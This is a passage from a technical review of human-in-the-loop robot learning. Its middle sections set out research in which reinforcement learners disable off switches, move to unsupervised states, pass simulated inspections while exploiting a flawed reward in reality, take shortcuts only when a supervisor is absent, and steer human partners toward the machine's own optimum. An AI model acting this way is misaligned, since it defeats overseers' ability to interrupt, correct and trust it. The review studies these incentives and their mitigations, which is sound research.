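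A frozen model also restricts what the robot can learn. BEE's residual policy gets its information about the scene only from the VLA's features and the robot's own position. If those features don't show whether a plug is slightly tilted, corrections can't teach the policy to respond to the tilt. BEE also restricts which parts of the action can change. On the snack task, the gripper always follows the VLA, so if the VLA opens it too early, the learner can adjust the arm's position but can't keep the gripper closed.

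Teegavarapu and colleagues' version of Q-OIL for VLAs has different restrictions. Its residual policy has its own image network, so it can learn to notice things the VLA misses. But it can change each joint command by only about 0.02 radians (just over one degree). That may be enough to line up a bottle with a pocket, but probably not to redirect an arm reaching for the wrong object.

They tested Q-OIL on two tasks for a two-armed robot, comparing it with a baseline that combined imitation and reinforcement learning on the same frozen VLA. In 30 attempts at putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded 50% of the time and the baseline never did. In 10 attempts at pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded 70% of the time and the baseline 30%, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. People controlled a smaller share of training steps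 with Q-OIL than with the baseline, 18.1% versus 25.2% on the backpack task and 10.7% versus 23.8% on the coffee task.

### Which results are comparable

HIL-SERL's success rate depends heavily on who runs it and on what task. It reached 100% in Luo and colleagues' tests, 75% to 90% in Lin and colleagues' tests of UniIntervene++, as low as 16% in Mo and colleagues' tests, and 0% in the BEE researchers' tests. Zhao, Jin and colleagues suggest that one reason is how far the objects can move. Theirs could move up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, which gives the robot much more to explore. Training time and the supervisor's skill also differ. Improvements over HIL-SERL in different laboratories therefore can't be compared with each other.

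| Method | Problem it addresses | Human-supervised methods tested in the same setup |
|---|---|---|
| Q-OIL | Credit for mistakes that bring help; poor corrections | HIL-SERL, RLIF, HG-DAgger |
| SiLRI | Corrections that are reliable only in some states | HIL-SERL, ConRFT, HG-DAgger |
| GAINS | Inconsistent timing; overestimation | HIL-SERL, RLIF, Sirius |
| OHP-RL | Corrections that show a direction rather than the best action | HIL-SERL, SiLRI, HG-DAgger, HACO, PVP |
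| BEE | Corrections that are reliable only in some dimensions | RLT on the same VLA; HIL-SERL and SiLRI without it |

*ReF-HIL* (September 2026) adds another approach, which shapes the critic's estimates around the actions that people chose. It compares this approach with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI on five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations per task.

None of these studies compares Q-OIL, GAINS, OHP-RL and BEE with one another, so they can't be ranked. They mostly change different parts of the algorithm, and an engineer could combine some of them. For example, Q-OIL's separate critics could supply the values for BEE's residual policy. But a bonus for corrections and a penalty for needing them would partly cancel out, so the engineer would have to test the balance between them separately.

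## Will a learner ignore, avoid or depend on being overridden?

A robot that learns from rewards may learn to avoid places where a supervisor often stops it, because it gets less reward there, even if the supervisor doesn't mind it being there. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

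### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world. The executed policy is

$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is what the robot does when interrupted, such as standing still. The function $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, determines whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, for example because a person has pressed a stop button. The number $\theta$ scales $I(s)$ down, so an interruption starts with probability $\theta I(s)$. Both $I$ and $\theta$ are part of the robot's software, and neither measures how often people press the button. This scheme is gating with $g = \theta I(s)$. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, its own policy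 $\pi$ approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

The definition requires $\theta$ to approach 1, but it can't always be 1 from the start. If a button press always stopped the robot at a certain doorway, the robot would never find out what was on the other side. The schedule $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$ satisfies the proof, but with $c = 1$ the robot would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that these schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that $\theta$ could rise faster in practice.

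Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a critic, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a close relative, needs a small change to be safely interruptible. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

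### When the policy's choice differs from the executed action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes this to any kind of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The paper's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$.

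This function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks what the policy would do in other situations before letting it act. It can also represent a worn-out motor or a safety filter. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) calls research on modified actions the closest formal abstraction of the overrides it studies in drones.

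Without overrides, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policy. With overrides they come apart:

| Objective | What training uses | Example | What the solution is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | The total reward each policy earns | Evolution strategies | The world with overrides |
| Bellman optimality | $r+\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | Q-learning | A world without overrides |
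| Virtual policy value | $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$ | Virtual Sarsa | A world without overrides |
| Empirical policy value | $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $P_A$ | Empirical Sarsa | A world with overrides at later steps but not at this one |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep what scores well, without using a critic. The other three methods train a critic and differ only in which next action they use to compute its target. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, and Empirical Sarsa uses the one actually carried out.

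Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions, and that Empirical Sarsa does so if a solution exists. A solution does not always exist. In their counterexample, an override occurs only if the policy chooses a certain action every time. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, that action is worth more than 2 and is the best choice. Once the policy always chooses it, the override lowers its value to −0.8, and switching away becomes better again.

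A learner can reduce the effect of overrides in two ways. It can move to states where overrides are less common, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also adapt its policy to avoid triggering an override in its current state, for example by looking acceptable to an inspector. They call this an adversarial policy incentive. Reward maximization creates both incentives, Empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither.

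### Two routes to a goal

Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, and each step before it multiplies the value by 0.9. The direct route takes three steps, but half the time a supervisor permanently stops the robot after the first step. A detour takes five steps and has no supervisor. If we ignore overrides, the direct route is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the detour $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. If we count them, the direct route is worth $0.5 \times 0.729 \approx 0.365$, less than the detour.

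The critics diverge at the first step of the direct route. It takes the robot to a place two steps from the goal, where continuing is worth 0.81 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the best next action, which is to continue, and so values the first step at $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. Virtual Sarsa uses the policy's choice, which is also to continue once the policy has stopped exploring. Empirical Sarsa averages over what really happens:

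$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0) \approx 0.365.$$

| Algorithm | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.729 | 0.590 | Direct route |
| Virtual Sarsa | 0.729 | 0.590 | Direct route |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.365 | 0.590 | Detour |
| Evolution strategy | 0.365 | 0.590 | Detour |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't avoid the supervisor, and as a result they earn an average reward of 0.365 for as long as the supervision continues, when they could have earned 0.590.

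### What the algorithms did in experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a similar test on a small grid. To reach a goal, the program has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the attempt ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the off switch. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that use small neural networks. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

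This result required changing Rainbow's code so that it learned from the executed action. The two-route example shows why the change was needed. If the log records "continue" when the supervisor has stopped the robot, continuing appears to be worth $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.405$. Q-learning then values the direct route at 0.365 and takes the detour.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on a slightly modified version of this grid. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tended to leave the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies, probably because of how the researchers set the learning rate.

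A second grid reversed which behaviour was desirable. A bottle of whisky on the way to the goal gave a small reward but made most later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignore changes to their future actions, and the other two algorithms avoided it. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by logging the proposed action for the whisky and the executed action for the off switch, but must know in advance which kind each modification is.

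Neither grid separates the two incentives, so Langlois and Everitt designed a third test. The program chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can complete the task properly, for a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 1 and 3. Before a real run, a supervisor simulates the policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real run, at a cost of 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. The average rewards below follow from these numbers:

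| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Empirical Sarsa moved to where there was no oversight, but did nothing to pass the inspection. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well only when it was being simulated. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they earned the least reward, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function is flawed.

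A learner that ignores overrides may still disable its off switch. In Leike and colleagues' grid, the button that disables the switch lies off the shortest path. If it lay on the path, a Q-learning agent would drive over it, since it assigns no value to staying interruptible. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, keeps its switch because it expects the human's decision to be informative.

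### Why "off-policy" is the wrong test

How a learner responds to overrides depends on whether its training objective includes their effect on later rewards. Leike and colleagues explained their results differently, saying that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones don't. Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa fit that explanation, but Virtual Sarsa doesn't. It is on-policy, because it evaluates the current policy's own choices, yet it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. The explanation also doesn't account for why Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are both on-policy, respond to overrides differently from each other.

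Small details of the algorithm can make Q-learning sensitive to overrides. Many versions speed up training by adding up the rewards from several executed steps before using the critic's estimate. The policy may not have chosen the actions that produced those rewards, so overrides affect what it learns. Leike and colleagues turned off this multi-step feature in Rainbow because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

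The theory also leaves out policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more probable and are common in training large models. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, on a three-way choice in which the override favoured whatever the policy made least likely. Its average reward was −0.54, against −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. So REINFORCE neither ignored the override as Q-learning does nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account to future work.

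### Using a correction without rewarding or punishing the override

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward function is right and that an override carries no information about the task. That is reasonable when a person stops the robot because of rain. But if a person stops it because it is crushing boxes, and the reward doesn't include damage, a safely interruptible robot will keep trying to crush them. In mixed-initiative control, most overrides are probably of this second kind. The learner should therefore learn from corrections which actions are good, without learning to seek or avoid being corrected.

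HIL-SERL does part of this. Its critic learns from the results of corrections but, like Virtual Sarsa's, estimates future reward using the policy's own next action. The takeover itself brings no reward. However, the robot can learn only what the reward measures. If the reward is for moving boxes, a gentler grip that takes just as long gets no extra reward.

A penalty for takeovers, as in RLIF, can supply the missing information, but it also makes overrides matter to an algorithm that would otherwise ignore them. Suppose Q-learning gets a penalty of $p$ for the step just before a halt. In the two-route example, the direct route is then worth $0.729 - 0.5p$, so the robot takes the detour if $p$ is above about 0.28. This is good if the supervisor stopped the robot because the direct route was dangerous. But the robot avoids the penalty whether a supervisor sees nothing wrong or nobody is watching,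 so it would also take a detour that was just as dangerous but unsupervised.

RLIF's critic can spread the penalty for a takeover back to a bad grasp many steps earlier, and in the same way to the decision to enter a supervised area. Limiting how far the penalty spreads would therefore also make it harder for the learner to correct the bad grasp.

A bonus has the opposite problem, as it can make a robot seek correction. Suppose the direct route is now unsupervised, and on the detour a person corrects the robot's second step, which earns a bonus of 0.2. With a single critic, the detour is worth $0.590 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.770$, so the robot takes the detour. Q-OIL's separate critics keep the bonus out of the value of earlier steps, so the direct route still has the higher value. They also make the person's action more attractive in the state where the person chose it, which is the purpose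 of a correction. Of the two signals, Q-OIL's bonus is therefore closer to the ideal, provided its task critic is accurate.

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the learner a "compensatory" reward for what it loses when interrupted. In the original two-route example, this reward would be 0.81 for each halt, which restores the direct route's value to 0.729 even for a reward maximizer. But the amount has to be accurate. If it is below about 0.50, the robot takes the detour, and if it is above 0.81, the robot does better when the supervisor halts it than when it reaches the goal.

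Sometimes a robot should take an interruption into account. Orseau and Armstrong mention one that is switched off every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist this, but it should avoid being halfway through a delicate job at that time. They suggest such cases may need a completely different solution.

### When the supervisor leaves

Someone who supervises a robot in training may not be there when it is in use. Suppose the direct route now passes a ledge where the robot has to turn, and a supervisor always makes the turn for it. The person and robot together earn 0.729. An evolution strategy gives the same score to a policy that would have turned and to one that would have driven off the ledge, because the supervisor's action replaces the policy's choice there. The second policy earns 0 once the supervisor leaves.

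Q-learning can do better, since it learns from the executed turn that turning leads to the goal. But it is guaranteed to work only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. If the supervisor never lets the robot drive straight on, Q-learning may overestimate the value of that action, as HIL-SERL's critic can. A more reliable supervisor makes this problem worse. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy of sometimes ignoring the button would mean occasionally letting the robot drive off the ledge. A simulator or a few labelled examples of failure would provide safer evidence.

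A policy that can act well alone may still behave differently when no supervisor is present. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, a supervisor is present in half of the attempts, and the program can observe whether the supervisor is there. A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile where the program loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow's indifference to overrides didn't help, because the supervisor in this grid changes the reward, not the action.

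Leike and colleagues suggest penalizing any statistical dependence between the program's actions and the supervisor's presence, or making inspections random so that the program always has a reason to behave as if watched. If the shortcut saved 4 points, unannounced inspections in more than about 13% of attempts would make taking it lower the program's expected score. Random inspections work only if the program can't detect them. Testing a policy without human help would reveal reliance on that help, as at the ledge, but not necessarily behavior that depends on the supervisor's presence, because a test can look different from ordinary use.

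### From small grids to large networks

The convergence proofs describe what happens after unlimited training, for a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action. They don't describe how a learner behaves during training, and they don't cover neural networks, which share what they learn across similar states. Overrides change which states a robot visits, and therefore which states its network trains on most. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push it towards. Leike and colleagues' results with Rainbow suggest that a small network on a simple grid can remain indifferent to overrides, but these results are weak evidence about large models.

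The analysis of incentives has a further weakness. Langlois and Everitt derive it from diagrams of which variables influence which. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, shows that two readings of one such diagram can lead to opposite conclusions about safety, and lists Langlois and Everitt's 2021 paper among the work this casts doubt on. The convergence proofs don't use the diagrams, so this objection doesn't affect them.

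Guarantees for one learner can also fail when there are several. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, but is afraid to when the car behind is too close. The car behind can therefore learn to prevent these overrides by following closely, which keeps both cars moving fast.

"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" defines learners as safely interruptible only if interruptions don't alter what they learn from each experience. It proves that Q-learners that observe only their own actions don't meet this definition, but that they do if every learner is told when any of them has been interrupted and discards those steps. Discarding is safe only if the interruption doesn't depend on how the step turned out. If people mark a step as interrupted only after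 seeing it end badly, the learner never sees the bad outcomes and will treat the action as safe.

Developers can also protect the override itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent can't tamper with them. This would rule out the button in Leike and colleagues' grid, but it wouldn't prevent the detour in the two-route example, because the robot there leaves the override intact and goes where nobody will use it.

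## What happens when the human and the machine both adapt?

The guarantees for overridden learners assume the person is part of a fixed environment. But people change how they act as they get used to a machine. Chiou and colleagues' operators were still improving after more than an hour with a simulated rescue robot whose software never changed. If the machine learns too, each party has to adjust to a partner that keeps changing, which researchers call co-adaptation. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that a single learner can have a strong guarantee of reaching a locally best solution, but no similar guarantee holds when the result also depends on another learner's actions.

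### Oscillation without learning

A person and a machine can form an unstable loop even if neither of them learns. Suppose a user steers a gripper towards a cup and corrects the remaining error $e$ at rate $k$, but each correction takes effect $d$ seconds late:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-d).$$

The error shrinks to zero only if $kd$ is below $\pi/2$ (about 1.57). At that limit, the corrections lag by a quarter of a cycle, so the gripper moves fastest as it passes the cup.

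With $k = 4$ per second and $d = 0.3$ seconds, $kd$ is 1.2, and the gripper overshoots and then settles. If assistance amplifies the user's commands by 1.5, $kd$ rises to 1.8 and every swing is larger than the last. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the gripper would still settle under the same assistance, because $kd$ would be back at 1.2.

Aviation engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. In October 1977, a test pilot was landing *Enterprise*, a Space Shuttle prototype, when the craft began to swing because his corrections took effect late. The swings died away when he eased off the controls. NASA later developed a filter that weakened the effect of rapid stick movements and so lowered $k$ when the pilot was working hardest.

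The gripper's user could solve the problem by learning to push two-thirds as hard, which brings the correction rate back to 4 per second. But if the machine also detects the oscillation and removes its own amplification at the same time, the rate drops to about 2.7 per second and the gripper becomes sluggish. There is then reason to strengthen both responses again.

### Two learners, one error

A small model can show when this back-and-forth settles. Let $h$ be the human's gain, meaning how strongly their signal responds to a target, and $m$ the machine's gain, meaning how much it multiplies that signal. A target one unit away produces a movement of $hm$, so the task is solved when $hm = 1$. Write $\varepsilon = 1 - hm$ for the error, and suppose that both parties learn by gradient descent on $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. Their updates are

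$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a\,m\,\varepsilon, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + b\,h\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the human's learning rate and $b$ is the machine's. Multiplying the two new gains and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \big[1-(a m^2 + b h^2)\big]\,\varepsilon - ab\,hm\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Close to a solution the last term is negligible, so each round multiplies the error by the expression in square brackets. The error shrinks only if that expression lies between −1 and 1, which requires

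$$a m^2 + b h^2 < 2.$$

Suppose both gains are 1. If only the human or only the machine learns, at a rate of 1.2, each round multiplies the error by −0.2, so the error changes sign but quickly disappears. If both learn at that rate, each corrects 120% of the error, or 240% together. The multiplier is then −1.4, and the error grows by 40% a round. An engineer who tested the machine only with a user who wasn't learning would miss this instability.

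Stability also depends on the gains. A human gain of 2 and a machine gain of 0.5 solve the task just as well as two gains of 1. With both learning rates at 0.8, the left side of the condition is 1.6 for the equal gains and 3.4 for the unequal ones. A pair that performs perfectly could therefore drift from the equal gains to the unequal ones with no loss of performance, and then become unstable.

### What effort penalties do

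Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, describes a model of this kind that she developed with Burden and Orsborn. It concerns neural interfaces, in which a decoder turns signals from the brain or muscles into commands. The user and the decoder each try to reduce the error and their own effort. For a target one unit away, their costs are

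$$c_H = (1-hm)^2+\lambda h^2, \qquad c_M = (1-hm)^2+\lambda m^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort.

This is a potential game because whenever a player changes their gain, the function $(1-hm)^2+\lambda h^2+\lambda m^2$ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. If both players reduce their costs in small enough steps, they also lower this shared function, so their gains can't cycle.

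When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the low points of this surface are at $h = m = \pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own gain. The penalty stops the pair from drifting towards unequal gains, but it also makes the cursor fall short of the target, because the product $hm$ is $1-\lambda$. In Madduri's simulation with ten signal channels and a penalty of 0.25, the cursor ended up covering three-quarters of the distance.

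In return, the learners can be faster. Madduri doesn't halve the squared error, so a rate of 0.6 in her model corresponds to 1.2 in the example above. For two equal rates $\alpha$ and a penalty of at most 0.5, the condition for settling works out as

$$\alpha\,(4-4\lambda) < 2.$$

Each learning rate must be below 0.5 with no penalty, below 0.67 with a penalty of 0.25, and below 1 with a penalty of 0.5. Madduri reports only the last limit and treats it as a separate requirement on each rate. That is correct at $\lambda = 0.5$, the only penalty at which the learners' updates don't interact. But with a weaker penalty, a decoder's safe rate again depends on how fast the user learns, which the designer usually doesn't know.

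### Fourteen people and an adaptive decoder

*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* tested this model's predictions with an interface controlled by muscle signals. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under a slightly different title.

Fourteen people controlled a cursor with the muscles of one forearm, trying to follow a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. A patch of 64 electrodes recorded their muscle activity, and the decoder converted it into a cursor velocity. Each person completed 16 trials of five minutes, and the decoder started every trial with random weights. About every 18 seconds, it calculated the weights $D^*$ that would have worked best on the latest data, with a penalty for large weights, and moved part of the way towards them:

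$$D_{\text{new}} = \alpha D_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)D^*.$$

In this formula, a larger $\alpha$ means slower learning. The slow decoder ($\alpha = 0.75$) closed a quarter of the gap at each update, and the fast one ($\alpha = 0.25$) closed three-quarters. Each trial allowed about 16 updates, enough for even the slow decoder to close 99% of the gap if $D^*$ stayed the same.

Participants improved significantly more with the slow decoder than with the fast one. By Madduri's estimates, their responses to the target also changed more over a trial with the slow decoder, perhaps because the fast one adapted before they could learn to match it.

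This result fits the model's prediction that a decoder can learn too fast, but there is a simpler explanation. Each calculation of $D^*$ used only about 20 seconds of noisy muscle signals. If the errors in successive calculations are independent, they cause about four times as much variance in the fast decoder's weights as in the slow decoder's. The fast decoder could therefore perform worse even if the user never learned anything. Madduri also notes that many successful decoders for brain implants adapt quickly, possibly because their users are more experienced.

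Making the effort penalty ten times larger did not significantly change how well people tracked the target. The decoder's weights became smaller, as intended, and the participants made up part of the difference, to varying degrees, by responding more strongly with their muscles. Some worked harder to keep the cursor moving at a similar speed, while others kept their effort about the same and accepted a slower cursor.

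A designer could therefore shift work onto the user without changing the performance score. In rehabilitation, this might be the aim. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Burden as suggesting an interface that draws out muscle activity a patient would find hard to produce on instruction. In a device for daily use, the same shift might just tire people out. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) discusses a broader version of this problem, "neuroadaptive overfitting", in which an assistance policy adapts to convenient signals at the expense of the user's lasting goals. For example, a communication aid might become faster while its messages gradually become less faithful to what the user means.

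### Which of them learned?

When a human and a machine improve together, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the human. Madduri estimated each user's behaviour by fitting a linear rule to short stretches of data, predicting the user's muscle activity from what was happening on the screen. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that these estimates describe the user and decoder together, not the user alone, because the decoder influences which situations the user faces.

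Suppose a user pushes with a force equal to the distance from the target, up to a maximum of 1. With a poor decoder, the cursor is often 2 units away, so the user pushes at 1 and the fitted gain (push divided by distance) is 0.5. A better decoder keeps the cursor within 0.5 units, and the fitted gain rises to 1. The user's gain appears to have doubled, although the user is still following the same rule.

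The fit can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in the user, which is the case Waggoner's formal proof covers. If a user responds with a gain of 1.5 for half of a stretch and 0.5 for the other half, in similar situations, the fitted gain is 1, the same as for a user with a steady gain of 1. The proof doesn't show that a fixed user can look like a learner, which requires a further condition, such as the upper limit on pushing in the first example. If a user follows an exactly linear rule without noise, the fit recovers that rule whatever the decoder does, provided the situations are varied enough.

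Regardless of these estimates, participants in the muscle experiment must have learned. They tracked better in the second half of the session than in the first, although both halves used the same eight decoder settings and the decoder restarted from random weights in every trial. How they learned is still uncertain, in particular whether they were reducing the cost in Madduri's model.

Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to help separate the user's response from the effects of the changing situation. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, likewise recommends that researchers report user-driven and model-driven improvement separately. A simpler check would be to restore the original decoder at the end of a session and measure how much the user had improved with it.

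Studies of variable autonomy have the same problem. If operators are still improving, as they were in Chiou and colleagues' study, whichever system they use second has an advantage. Alternating the order between participants cancels this out only if practice with either system helps equally with the other. Thresholds can also go out of date, because Chiou and colleagues tuned their software's switching rule to the timing of operators in earlier trials, and more practised operators might want to switch at different moments.

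### When people exploit the machine's reactions

In Madduri's model, the user learns by gradient descent and treats the decoder as fixed at each step. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested how people respond to an adapting machine in an abstract game where the two sides had different objectives.

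Each participant moved a cursor left or right, which set a number $h$ between −1 and 1. The machine chose a number $m$, which the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and participants were told to keep it as small as possible. The machine's own cost was $\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$. If the machine treats $h$ as fixed, it minimizes this cost by setting $m = h$, which copies the participant.

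The researchers chose the two cost formulas so that different ways of playing would lead to different outcomes. The costs below follow from those formulas:

| Outcome | What it means | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each does the best they can, given what the other is doing | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | The person makes the best choice, allowing for how the machine will react | 0.080 | 0.020 |
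| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | Each correctly anticipates the other's reactions and makes the best choice given them | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium | The machine reacts in a way that makes its own favourite outcome the person's best choice | 0.096 | 0 |

Twenty people took part in each of three experiments. In the first, the machine used gradient descent at seven different speeds. At the lowest speed it didn't move at all, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium, partly because the researchers had fixed the machine at its Nash value. At the highest speed the machine copied the person at once. People in effect discovered that they could control both numbers, and they moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium, which was better for them.

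Chasnov and colleagues point out that this wouldn't have happened if people had also been using gradient descent, because changing the machine's speed doesn't change where two such learners settle. The result is therefore evidence against a key assumption of Madduri's model, at least for a simple game. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also found that a slow machine moves the outcome towards the Nash equilibrium.

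Fast adaptation helped people in the game but hurt them in the muscle experiment, probably because the machines were adapting to different kinds of information. In the game, the machine received an exact reading of the person's current action and reached the best response in one step. The muscle decoder was fitting noisy data from the previous 20 seconds, and by then the user might already have been doing something else.

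In the second experiment, the machine also learned how people reacted to it. It used a rule of the form $m = Lh + \text{constant}$, changed the constant between two 20-second trials, and compared the results. For example, if its own action rose by 0.10 and the person's fell by 0.02, it estimated their reaction as −0.2. It then calculated its best slope $L$, which in this example is 1.17 instead of 1. After ten rounds, the slopes had moved significantly towards the values for consistent conjectures, but the actions had not. This left the people better off and the machine worse off. Modelling its partner accurately didn't help the machine, because the people also adapted to its new rule.

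### How the machine steered people

The third machine tried two slightly different slopes in successive trials, measured which gave it the lower cost, and moved its slope in that direction. It did this without modeling the person. Over ten rounds, its adjustments brought people to $h = 0$, the best point for the machine.

People ended up there because the machine's rule determined how their own cost changed as they moved. In theory, the slope that achieves this is 5/11. If the machine plays $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$, a person's cost is approximately

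$$0.397h^2 + 0.096.$$

A person who tries moving left or right sees the bar grow either way and returns to zero. Zero is their best choice, but only because of how the machine reacts. If the machine held its action at 0 instead, the person could lower their cost by moving to about −0.13.

Compared with the start of the experiment, the machine did better and people did worse. In theory, people's cost rises by 20%, from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still below the 0.144 they would have had at the Nash equilibrium. So a machine that steers people in its own interest can leave them better off than one that never adapts, and whether it harms them depends on which outcome it is compared with.

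The final slopes differed significantly from the predicted 5/11, but the machine's final costs did not differ significantly from its optimum. With 20 people, the lack of a significant difference in costs is only weak evidence that the machine reached the optimum exactly. The setting was also artificial. Participants earned $2 for a session of about 10 to 14 minutes, had nothing at stake in the game, and couldn't see what the machine was doing. Someone who used a device for months might notice the pattern and refuse to cooperate.

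Even so, the algorithm was very simple. It needed only a measure of its own success and the chance to try small variations, with no estimate of what people wanted. An assistive device that tuned itself to minimize battery use, for example, could find settings that made its user move less, even if nobody had designed it to.

### Could the machine stay fixed?

If two learners can disturb each other, one option is to let only the person learn. According to *From Neurons to Conversation*, people can learn to use a fixed decoder by trial and error, but only within the patterns of brain activity that the decoder can pick up.

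Some theory supports letting both adapt. In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) modelled the user and the decoder as two adapting controllers, and in simulation performance improved as both adapted. Later work by Merel and colleagues, which Madduri summarizes, instead recommended calculating in advance the decoder that would work best once the user had adapted to it. That decoder then stays fixed while the user learns to match it.

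In the two-gain model, a fixed decoder removes the machine's term from the stability condition, leaving $a m^2 < 2$. But the choice of $m$ becomes critical. The table shows what happens to a user who learns at a rate of 1.2:

| Fixed machine gain | Gain the user needs | Each round multiplies the error by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.95 | Needs 14 rounds to halve the error, and a lot of effort |
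| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | Learns quickly |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −1.7 | Never settles |

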